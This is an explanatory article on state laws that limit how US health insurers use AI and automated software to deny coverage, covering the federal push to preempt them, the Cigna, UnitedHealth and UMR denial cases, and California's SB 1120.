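# State limits on AI in health insurance decisions and the federal effort to override state AI laws

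## How insurers decide what to cover, and who regulates them

U.S. health insurers check much of the care that doctors order before agreeing to pay for it, and most large insurers now use artificial intelligence (AI) somewhere in their business. Since 2024, more than a dozen states have passed laws on how insurers may use AI to refuse or reduce coverage. The federal government wants to override many state AI laws.

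KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* drew national attention to the conflict in February 2026. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas had passed limits in 2025, and Illinois and California the year before. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, wanted to restrict AI in claims processing and let the state inspect algorithms. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had threatened states whose AI rules he judged excessive with lawsuits and the loss of some federal money. Politicians did not split neatly by party. DeSantis and Maryland's Democrats wanted limits, while KFF Health News placed Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, on Trump's side. That is somewhat unfair to Newsom, who signed California's insurance law but vetoed broader AI bills. A Sacramento lobbyist attributed the vetoes to the state budget's reliance on technology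 stocks. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, nearly two-thirds of Democrats and just over three in five Republicans had concerns about AI. Legislators even copied one another's provisions, according to a lawyer quoted in Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025). Her firm, which tracks the bills, had counted more than 250 health AI bills in 47 states by mid-October 2025. Of these, 33 became law, including some about therapy chatbots rather than insurers.

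### From a doctor's order to an appeal

When a surgeon orders a knee operation, the surgeon's office first has to find out whether the insurer requires prior authorization, meaning that the insurer decides whether to cover care before it is given. If so, the office sends the diagnosis, the medical records and an explanation of why the patient needs surgery. Software already does much of this work. It can look up the insurer's rules, pull notes from the electronic record, fill in the form and draft the letter. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, cites a case study in which generative AI cut the time needed to draft such a letter for orthopedic surgery from 1–2 hours to 10 minutes.

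At the insurer, other software converts the documents into a searchable format and checks whether anything is missing. The insurer may refuse the request at this point on administrative grounds, because the plan excludes the service, the surgeon is outside the network, or the form is incomplete. Otherwise the decision depends on medical necessity, the contractual and legal test of whether the patient needs this treatment for this condition. The process of applying that test is called utilization review. A program compares the patient's record with the insurer's clinical criteria and, if they match, can approve the request without anyone at the insurer reading it.

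When they don't match, the program usually passes the file to a human reviewer. Most health plans do not let an automated system issue a denial, according to MACPAC, though the commission bases this on public information about the plans. The reviewer can approve the operation, ask for more records, approve less than the surgeon requested, or refuse. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage on grounds of medical necessity is called an adverse determination, a term central to most of the state laws.

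A patient who is denied coverage can ask the insurer to reconsider (an internal appeal) and, if that fails, take the case to external review by a body independent of the plan. Some software tools write the appeal letter from the patient's records and plan documents, and others predict which denials an appeal is likely to overturn.

Insurers on the marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act denied about 20% of all claims in 2023, and patients appealed only 1% of the 73 million in-network denials, according to *States try to rein in health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*, a 2025 report by the news service Stateline, republished by InsuranceNewsNet. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford University policy brief by Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), cites an overturn rate of nearly 82% for appealed prior authorization denials in Medicare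 Advantage, the form of Medicare that private insurers run. This rate can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But with so few appeals, many wrong denials presumably stand.

Even after approving an operation, the insurer reviews the hospital's bill to decide whether and how much to pay, a step called claims review. Programs check for duplicate bills, suspected fraud and billing codes that seem too high for the care described. If the insurer disagrees with a code, it may pay as if the hospital had provided a cheaper service, a practice known as downcoding. During a long hospital stay, the insurer also reassesses the patient's need for care, which is called concurrent review.

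These distinctions determine how far a state law reaches. According to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health research nonprofit KFF, almost all the state laws concern utilization review. They do not necessarily cover administrative decisions, such as a finding that the plan excludes the care. An automated step can therefore lead to a denial of coverage without being subject to the state's AI law.

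### Fixed rules, predictions and generated text

Insurers were automating decisions long before anyone called it AI. The oldest method uses fixed rules written by a person, such as "if the patient has this diagnosis, approve this test." The program always gives the same answer for the same information, and anyone with access to the rules can trace how it reached that answer.

Developers train predictive models on past claims to estimate, for example, how likely a new request is to meet the criteria or how many days of care a patient will need. It is harder to determine why a model produced a particular estimate, which makes a decision based on it harder to contest. Mello and colleagues also warn that a model trained on an insurer's earlier decisions treats past denials as correct and can reproduce the wrongful ones.

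Insurers use generative models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarize medical records and draft correspondence. A summary may omit or invent a fact, and it can give the reviewer a view of the case before they open the file. Mello and colleagues therefore recommend that human reviewers assess complex requests without an AI summary that recommends denial.

Whether fixed rules count as AI depends on the definition. MACPAC uses the word "automation" to cover both fixed rules and AI, while the wording of state laws varies. According to *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (KLRD, 2026), a briefing by the Kansas legislature's research staff, California's law covers AI, algorithms and similar tools, and Nebraska's concerns the output of AI. Arizona's law requires a health care provider to review a claim or request independently before the insurer denies it, and bars denials that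 rest solely on any other source. Illinois prohibits sole reliance on an "algorithmic automated process". An insurer that used only a table of fixed rules would fall fairly clearly under the wording in Arizona and Illinois, and less clearly under Nebraska's.

The same ambiguity affects insurers' public statements. David Cordani, the chief executive of Cigna, told a House committee in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial". Cigna faces lawsuits over how it denies claims, and a spokesperson said that its process "is not powered by AI". Both statements are hard to interpret without knowing whether the speaker counts fixed rules as AI.

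### What the regulators' survey found

The best evidence on how widely insurers use these tools comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators. In October 2024, sixteen states, using their authority to examine companies' conduct, sent a questionnaire to large health insurers, and 93 answered. Of those, 78 (84%) were using AI or machine learning, according to the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*.

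The 84% figure has since appeared in many accounts of coverage denials, where it can mislead because it includes companies that use AI for any purpose, such as advertising or fraud detection. The regulators did not count simple scorecards that map a characteristic to a decision by fixed rules, but they did count some long-established statistical methods that many people would not call AI.

The survey's answers about prior authorization conflict, so any single percentage for it deserves some suspicion. In response to the general question, only 18 companies reported AI already in production for prior authorization, against 31 for processing claims and 42 for utilization and quality management. But when regulators asked about individual policies specifically, 29 companies said they had AI in production to review requests for approval. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner,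 gave the prior authorization figure as 29% in a memo to fellow regulators, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025). That percentage matches 18 of the 62 responses that named a current or planned use, so it is not a share of all 93 companies. Mello and colleagues give 37% from the same survey.

The denial figure in the NAIC report's summary, 12% of companies, needs the most care because it includes insurers that were only researching the use of AI. The survey asked insurers selling individual policies whether they used, planned to use or were exploring AI to review requests for denial. Nine of 76 said yes. Four of them had such a system in production, and five were still at the research stage.

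In early 2025, few insurers told regulators that they used AI in denials. Many more said they used it, or hoped to, for approvals, and several said that a person makes every adverse decision. These answers are limited evidence because they are nearly two years old and the survey covered only plans in which an insurance company pays the claims, plus student plans. It left out the employer plans that insurers only administer, which cover far more people.

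The survey also asked whether companies checked their models. Of the 84 that answered, 63 tested the models' results for bias and 69 documented how accurate the models were.

### The case for AI in claims work

Insurers approve most prior authorization requests. In those cases, review only makes patients wait and gives doctors paperwork, so a program that immediately approved the clear cases would help nearly everyone involved and give reviewers more time for the difficult ones. Insurers also argue that review itself is worthwhile. MACPAC cites estimates of wasteful spending in American health care that range from $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year. It also cites some studies in which prior authorization cut costs without harming quality, though other studies found harm to patients.

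Insurers also face tighter federal deadlines. A 2024 rule from the federal agency that runs Medicare cuts the time Medicaid's private plans have to make a standard decision from 14 days to seven. It also requires payers to give doctors a specific reason for a refusal. The rule's provisions take effect in 2026 and 2027.

Vendors have moved quickly to sell into this market. On February 4, 2026, Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, announced two products (Optum, 2026). Digital Auth Complete runs inside a hospital's electronic record system, where it determines whether a request is necessary, gathers the documents and submits them. InterQual Auth Accelerator, which is for insurers, reads the submitted records and compares them with clinical criteria. Insurers can choose anything from guided human review to fully automatic approval. Optum says the product "does not auto-deny cases".

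The company reports a 56% cut in review time for insurers. For hospitals, it reports 45% fewer manual steps and a 96% approval rate on first submission in recent deployments by its partner, Humata Health. These are the seller's own early figures. Becker's *Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers* reported that the insurer product had been in trials with two large health plans only since late 2025. The first customer was not due to be fully live until April. The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same hospitals won approval before. There is little independent evidence. Mello and colleagues call concrete evidence on the use and effectiveness of these tools "scarce", and the often-quoted median approval time of 29 seconds, which MACPAC repeats, comes from UnitedHealth Group.

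The strongest worry is that AI could make each review cheaper and so let insurers review more care and refuse more of it. Human review is expensive, which limits how many treatments an insurer can sensibly review. The same software could shorten the wait for a knee operation and add a review to a blood test that never needed one. Which effect is larger will depend on how insurers use the savings, and they have incentives in both directions.

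Hospitals and patients also use AI. Hospitals use it to record consultations, write up visits and assign billing codes, and KFF notes that these tools can steer bills toward codes that pay more. Insurers then use AI to audit the bills. Each side may save money while the health system as a whole spends more, but nobody has yet measured the net effect. Patients can use services that write appeals for them, some free and some for a fee. These services carry a privacy risk because the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers insurers and health care providers but not the technology companies to which patients may upload records.

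AHIP, the largest trade group for insurers, wants a "consistent, national approach" instead of differing state rules. The Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of laws takes time away from patients. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, supports the state laws.

### Who regulates which plan

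The rules that protect a patient depend on who pays the claims. In a fully insured plan, an insurance company pays them, and the states regulate that company. In a self-insured plan, the employer pays them, usually hiring an insurer to run the plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on private employers' benefit plans, shields self-insured plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects that it would also block state AI laws on claims review for those plans. When federal law overrides state law, it is called preemption, and ERISA's preemption of state insurance law long predates Trump's order.

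Two neighbors whose cards come from the same insurer and whose requests go through the same software can therefore have different rights. Neither is likely to know which kind of plan they have.

| Coverage | Main regulator | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Self-insured employer plans | US Department of Labor, for private employers | Roughly 110 million (estimate, 2026) |
| Fully insured employer plans | State insurance departments | Roughly 45 million (estimate, 2026) |
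| Marketplace plans | States, above a federal minimum | Part of about 90 million in state-regulated coverage (2025) |
| Medicaid | States and the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency | Part of the same 90 million |
| Medicare Advantage | Federal Medicare and Medicaid agency | 35 million (2026) |

KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) reports that almost 157 million people under 65 have employer coverage and that 71% of covered workers are in self-insured plans, up from 67% in KFF's *Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025). If workers' families divide in the same proportion, about 110 million people are in self-insured plans, which are beyond the reach of state law. This number is commonly overstated. Stateline's report put it at 156 million, which is roughly the number with employer coverage of any kind, including fully insured plans.

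Even that figure is probably too high for the number of people ERISA places outside state law, since the survey includes state and local government employers and ERISA exempts only private employers' plans. (Stateline's 90 million includes plans for state workers, so the table's rows overlap somewhat.) At firms with 200 or more workers, 85% of covered workers are in self-insured plans, compared with 25% at smaller firms. Many small firms now buy "level-funded" plans, which combine a small self-funded part with insurance against large losses and avoid some of the requirements on ordinary insured plans.

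ERISA gives patients some protection of its own. It requires employer plans to provide a "full and fair" review of every claim, including private employers' fully insured plans, which must also follow state law. The Department of Labor's *Annual Report on Self-Insured Group Health Plans* (2022) counted about 139 million people in self-insured and fully insured ERISA plans in 2019. The department has never said what a full and fair review means when software does part of the reviewing. Employers also have a legal duty to act in the interest of the people in their plans and to monitor the companies they hire. Courts have rarely applied that duty to health plans, and KFF reports that no enrollee has yet successfully sued an employer over it.

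Medicare Advantage had 35 million members in 2026, or 55% of those eligible, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (2026). The federal agency that runs Medicare sets the coverage rules for these plans, and since 2024 it has required them to judge medical necessity based on each patient's circumstances.

The states and the federal government both regulate Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. States run it, largely decide which services need prior authorization, and can add limits of their own. The federal agency sets minimum rules and approves the states' contracts with private plans. Those rules already require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make any decision to deny care in a private Medicaid plan, but they don't mention software. In June 2026 MACPAC recommended federal guidance clarifying that automation alone may not issue a denial, and a matching rule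 for the part of Medicaid in which states pay doctors directly. It also asked states to make plans disclose their use of automation, because neither the states nor the federal government can currently see much of it.

Some of what MACPAC heard supports the insurers' complaint that differences between state laws create confusion and compliance costs. But some states and plans said they were holding back from automation because there was no federal guidance. Their obstacle was too little federal regulation, which complicates the case for removing state rules without replacing them.

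### The 2023 model bulletin

In 2023, before most of the state laws passed, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, a template that each state's insurance department can issue as guidance without waiting for its legislature. KFF counted at least 25 states that had done so by early April 2026. NAIC (2025) had already put the number at nearly 30 in May 2025, perhaps because it included related guidance.

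The bulletin covers every kind of state-regulated insurance, from car policies to health plans. It says that existing laws, including those against unfair trade practices and discrimination, apply to a decision whether or not the insurer used a computer to help make it. It tells insurers to adopt controls against harmful results and written policies on how they use AI. Regulators may ask how an insurer or its vendor developed a system, how it performs, and what testing and audits it has undergone. Nearly 92% of the companies in the 2024–25 survey said they had governance principles modeled on the NAIC's.

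The bulletin offers little direct help to a patient who has been denied coverage for a knee operation. It gives a regulator grounds to examine the insurer's system, but it does not require a clinician to make the decision. Like other state insurance rules, it does not apply to self-insured plans.

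## Automated denials at Cigna, UnitedHealth and UMR

Two systems come up often in the argument over automated denials: Cigna's PxDx, which checks bills against a fixed list of rules after treatment, and UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Patients have sued over both. The Labor Department also sued UMR, a UnitedHealth company that administers employers' health plans, for denying claims in bulk, and the case settled. None of these disputes has gone to trial, so most of what the public knows comes from allegations, internal records that reporters obtained, and the insurers' accounts.

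### Cigna's PxDx

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors the company employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found from internal records that this doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

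PxDx is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures and, for each one, the diagnoses for which it would pay. When a bill arrived, a program checked its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If they matched, Cigna could pay automatically. If they didn't, the program marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed off on a batch electronically without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

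Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The figures come from a company spreadsheet that lists the number of cases per doctor, and former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that every case counted was a denial. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers. Nobody outside the company knows how many claims PxDx approved over the same period, so the denial rate can't be calculated. The figures also don't show how many of the denials were wrong.

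The system, which was no more advanced than a lookup table, made it worthwhile for Cigna to deny small claims. An ordinary medical denial passes through a nurse and a doctor and can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many of the cheaper bills. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. Company officials estimated that this would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. They warned in a presentation of "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test anyway. This is at least one documented example to support the worry that cheaper review leads to more review.

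Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, defended it to ProPublica. He said the list picked out unneeded or even harmful care, which Cigna had a right to refuse, and that individual review would mean hiring many more doctors. That defense seems reasonable for a test that is never appropriate for a given diagnosis, but it fits van Terheyden's case poorly. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was meant to find one. An independent reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

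Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews never deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. The reviews do not deny care, but the patient may then owe the bill. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to explain further. Ron Howrigon, another former executive, disputed that Cigna had built the system to approve claims, since it had been paying them all before.

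PxDx compares codes with a list that people wrote, which involves no machine learning. In its answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is even an "algorithm". Its later statement to KFF Health News that the denial process "is not powered by AI" may well be accurate. But the patients' complaint is that no doctor looked at their claims, which doesn't depend on whether the system uses AI.

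David Cordani told a House Ways and Means Committee hearing on affordability in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", but this would not rule out bulk denials by fixed rules. Executives from UnitedHealth and other large insurers also appeared at the hearing. According to KFF Health News, the executives either denied using the most advanced technology to reject requests and claims or avoided the subject. Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials made on clinical grounds, KFF reports, but PxDx is used later, when claims are reviewed.

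### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the patients accuse Cigna's doctors of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". They also say Cigna misled customers by promising in its policies that a medical director would decide what was necessary. Cigna answered that the suits rest on "a fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

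Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead at the end of March 2025. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits but gave them leave to amend it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, because, by Cigna's account, PxDx had not evaluated their bills. A patient who guesses wrong about what produced a denial can therefore lose the right to sue over it, and Van Terheyden knew nothing about PxDx when his denial letter arrived.

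The other three plaintiffs kept two claims, one under ERISA for relief other than benefits and one under California's unfair competition law. Only two plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Its witnesses were testifying just once to cover both this case and *Snyder v. Cigna*, a parallel class action in Connecticut.

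### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, describes the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026). Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a class action filed in November 2023, which alleges that nH Predict ended his coverage.

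Unlike PxDx, nH Predict is a predictive model. It belongs to naviHealth, which began managing post-hospital care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019 and became part of UnitedHealth in 2020. The model compares a new patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar earlier patients in a database of about six million, according to Potter. It then estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy they will need and how far they are likely to recover.

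UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of what happens next. A care coordinator, typically a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's discharge and help choose the date of the next review. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a physician. Only the physician can deny coverage, by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, the company says, without relying on nH Predict. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians work for naviHealth. The coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorization since May 2023.

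The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict replaced the doctors. Potter cites reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and that staff who missed it could be disciplined.

Both sides could be partly right, since a physician may sign every denial while the model's estimate influences which patients the physician reviews and when. Even by UnitedHealth's account, the estimate helps set the review date. An estimate that is too short could bring a patient up for review too early, and a coordinator with a 1% target would have a reason to refer anyone who stayed longer than estimated. How much this matters depends on how often coordinators departed from the estimate and what happened when they did.

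### What a 90% reversal rate measures

The *Lokken* complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. Posts about the case that spread online in September 2026 wrongly called the second figure a "90% error rate", though it covers only denials that patients appealed.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials. If patients appeal 0.2% of them, there are 200 appeals, and 180 succeed. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800. If those were all correct, the error rate would be 0.18%. If they were all wrong, it would be 99.98%. More generally, for an appeal rate *a*, a reversal rate *r* and an unknown error rate *u* among the denials that nobody appealed:

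error rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

With the complaint's numbers, this is 0.0018 + 0.998*u*. The 90% has almost no effect on the answer.

*u* is plausibly below 90%, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but it need not be low, because a frail patient in a nursing home may have a strong case and no energy to pursue it. A reversal is also imperfect evidence of a mistake, since the appeal sometimes includes records that the first reviewer never had. The plaintiffs in a similar suit against Humana, which also used nH Predict, allege that Humana pays when a case reaches an administrative law judge to avoid scrutiny of the model. If they are right, some of the reversals behind their own figure of more than 90% are tactical concessions.

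Potter also gives figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so at least one denial in eleven, or roughly 300,000, was overturned. We don't know how many of the rest were wrong. I would put more weight on the overturned share than on the 90% figure. But it covers reviews with and without software, so we can't tell from it whether AI caused any of the denials.

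Members of Congress have also applied reversal rates too broadly. In 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wrote to Cigna about PxDx and cited a reversal rate of about 80% for prior authorization denials, ProPublica reported. If the figures were "at all illustrative", she wrote, Cigna's customers were paying for care that their plans should cover. The rate may not be a good guide to PxDx denials, because PxDx rejects bills for cheap tests after they are done, and the people who appeal those denials probably differ from those who appeal prior authorization denials.

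### The Senate subcommittee's figures

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on Medicare Advantage denials of care after hospital stays. The report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) on what documents UnitedHealth must produce in the lawsuit.

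The increase in the denial rate is large, and its timing fits the plaintiffs' theory. But when UnitedHealth introduced the model in 2019, it also handed the work to another company, whose staff, training or procedures could have raised the rate. The pandemic then disrupted hospitals and nursing homes from 2020. The denial rate also doesn't show whether the extra denials were wrong or whether the insurer had been approving too much before.

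Comparing denials across types of facility is a fairly simple way to separate the effect of nH Predict from that of naviHealth's other practices. UnitedHealth says naviHealth manages stays in nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, but uses nH Predict only for nursing facilities. If denials rose just as fast at the two types of hospital, the cause was probably something else about naviHealth. If they rose mainly at nursing facilities, the case against the model would be much stronger. The lawsuit may not settle this, because the court refused to order the production of documents about policies and practices at facilities where naviHealth does not use the model.

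### What the courts have decided about nH Predict

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law preempts them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on anyone's Medicare benefits.

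A judge of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky adopted much of this reasoning in August 2025 in *Barrows v. Humana*. The plaintiffs allege that Humana disciplined or fired employees who departed from nH Predict, refused to show patients its reports, and issued new denials to patients who had just won an appeal. The *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) allows claims for breach of contract, breach of good faith, unjust enrichment and fraud to proceed, and dismisses four others. The judge wrote in one sentence that federal law preempts the unjust enrichment claim, but the final order lets that claim continue. At this stage a judge must assume that the allegations are true, so neither ruling establishes that they are.

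Humana calls the allegations "categorically false" in the parties' *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025). It says physicians made every decision to deny this care, judging each case individually and only by Medicare's criteria.

The surviving claims are narrower than the publicity suggests. A complete victory on the contract claims would establish only that an insurer broke a promise about who makes decisions, not that nH Predict is inaccurate or that Medicare law forbids its use. The Kentucky court said explicitly that the Medicare question was not before it. An insurer might also avoid similar claims in the future by changing the wording of its plan documents.

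In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what it was for, and whether the company meant it to replace physicians' decisions. Some of the documents date back to 2017, before UnitedHealth used the tool. The order also covers projected savings from buying naviHealth, the evaluation and discipline of coordinators and physicians, government investigations, and the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board. But the company can withhold the model's data, rules and source code, so the case may reveal much more about how staff used the estimates than about how accurate they were.

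By August 2026 the two sides were disputing whether members had overpaid for their insurance. The plaintiffs argue that members would not have paid the same premiums had they known about nH Predict. UnitedHealth wanted to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that the request came more than a year too late. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists a second amended answer on September 4, so the court probably allowed at least some change.

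All three suits now depend on class certification, the court's decision on whether a few named patients may sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Certification matters a great deal because a typical loss is a $350 blood test. Humana argues that the proposed class, which it says probably includes millions of people, is unsuitable. The dates below come from the Cigna parties' stipulation, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) and the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026).

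| Lawsuit | Claims that survived dismissal | Class motion due | Insurer's response due |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* | ERISA claim for relief other than benefits; California unfair competition | October 29, 2026 (proposed) | January 11, 2027 (proposed) |
| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | Breach of contract; breach of good faith | December 31, 2026 | March 4, 2027 |
| *Barrows v. Humana* | Breach of contract; breach of good faith; unjust enrichment; fraud | October 15, 2026 | January 13, 2027 |

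The Minnesota court issued more scheduling orders in August and September, so the *Lokken* dates may have moved. The plaintiffs' final briefs in all three cases are due in March or April 2027, and rulings on class status are unlikely before then.

### The Labor Department's case against UMR

UMR's alleged method was closer to PxDx than to nH Predict. An administrator should check whether the patient needed the care before denying a claim on medical grounds. The Labor Department alleged that UMR skipped this step and used an automated process to deny claims in bulk, with no human review. KFF, which describes the case without naming the company, notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI.

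The Department of Labor argued that UMR had broken ERISA's existing rules on handling claims and had failed in its legal duty to plan members. That argument applies whether an administrator uses a lookup table or a neural network, so it avoids the dispute over what counts as AI that Cigna's statements could prompt. It also applies to self-insured plans, which state AI laws mostly can't reach. The settlement set up a fund to compensate people for improperly denied claims, but no court ruled on whether bulk denials of this kind are illegal.

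## California's law of 2024

On September 28, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1120, which limits how health insurers may use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Josh Becker, the Democratic state senator who wrote it, called it the Physicians Make Decisions Act. He argued in a statement from his office that AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care. The state Senate first passed the bill 37–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024). Pluribus News reported that the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill and that the legislature received no written opposition.

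That is a little surprising, since insurers fought a Rhode Island bill on AI in coverage denials the following year, as its sponsor told KFF Health News. They may have felt they had less to lose in California, where the law already allowed only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120 applied that rule to software and added conditions the software must meet.

### Which plans and tools it covers

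SB 1120 added nearly identical AI rules to two parts of state law. One part covers "health care service plans", California's term for health maintenance organizations and similar plans, which the Department of Managed Health Care regulates. The other covers health insurers, which the Department of Insurance regulates. Both apply to companies that review requests on an insurer's behalf, so an insurer can't avoid the rules by using a vendor's tool. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 1120*, 2024).

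The law covers private plans in Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, only if the state obtains any federal approval it needs and doesn't put federal funding at risk. It mostly doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage plans. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (2024), a letter to the plans it regulates, exempts Medicare Advantage from that year's new laws except where otherwise specified in the letter. ERISA probably prevents the law from applying to private employers' self-insured plans.

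The rules apply to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses in utilization review before, during or after treatment. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, but this definition is almost unnecessary because the rules also cover other software. Cigna has argued that its PxDx system is not an algorithm, but this would help it little under the law's wording because PxDx is software.

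### What the software may rely on

A tool must base its determination on the patient's medical history, the individual circumstances that the requesting doctor describes, and other relevant information in the clinical record, "as applicable". It may not rely "solely on a group dataset". A similar federal rule had applied to Medicare Advantage plans since January 2024.

The ban on group data applies only to decisions based "solely" on such data. UnitedHealth's nH Predict, for example, relies on data about earlier patients but also uses the new patient's own details, so an insurer could argue that the ban does not cover the tool. The ban would more clearly prohibit a program that ended every patient's rehabilitation after the average stay for their type of fracture.

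PxDx would probably fail the first requirement, because it used only the codes on a bill. The law came too late to help the patients who were already suing Cigna in California.

Insurers must also apply a tool "fairly and equitably", and its use may not discriminate, directly or indirectly, in violation of state or federal law. The Assembly committee's analysis warned that the data used in AI often contains bias, which a model can reinforce while appearing neutral. Insurers may not use patient data beyond its "intended and stated purpose", in line with HIPAA and the state's medical privacy law. This could prevent an insurer from using the records in a knee surgery request to develop an unrelated product, though that depends largely on how broadly the insurer describes the purpose.

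The broadest condition is that a tool may not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". Taken literally, this would make an insurer liable for any wrongful denial that software contributed to. The law doesn't define harm, and it is hard to predict how a regulator would apply the clause.

### Who may deny care

A tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity, whatever information it uses. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

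California's law requires a clinician to consider the individual case whatever the software recommends. This is stricter than KLRD's summary, a ban on using AI as the "sole means" of denying care, which makes the law sound like a sole-basis rule. Under a sole-basis rule, AI output may inform a denial but may not be the only ground for it. A doctor who approved a batch of denials without opening the files, as former Cigna doctors described, would almost certainly break California's rule. But the law doesn't stop a clinician from seeing the software's recommendation first, and it sets no minimum review time, so a doctor who opened each file briefly and always agreed with the software would be much harder to catch.

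The law is also unclear about automatic approvals. If only a clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity", then a program that approves a knee operation by itself seems to break the rule, because an approval is a determination too. I doubt the legislature meant this, because the older rule on who may decide restricts only denials and changes, and the new one refers to software making determinations of its own.

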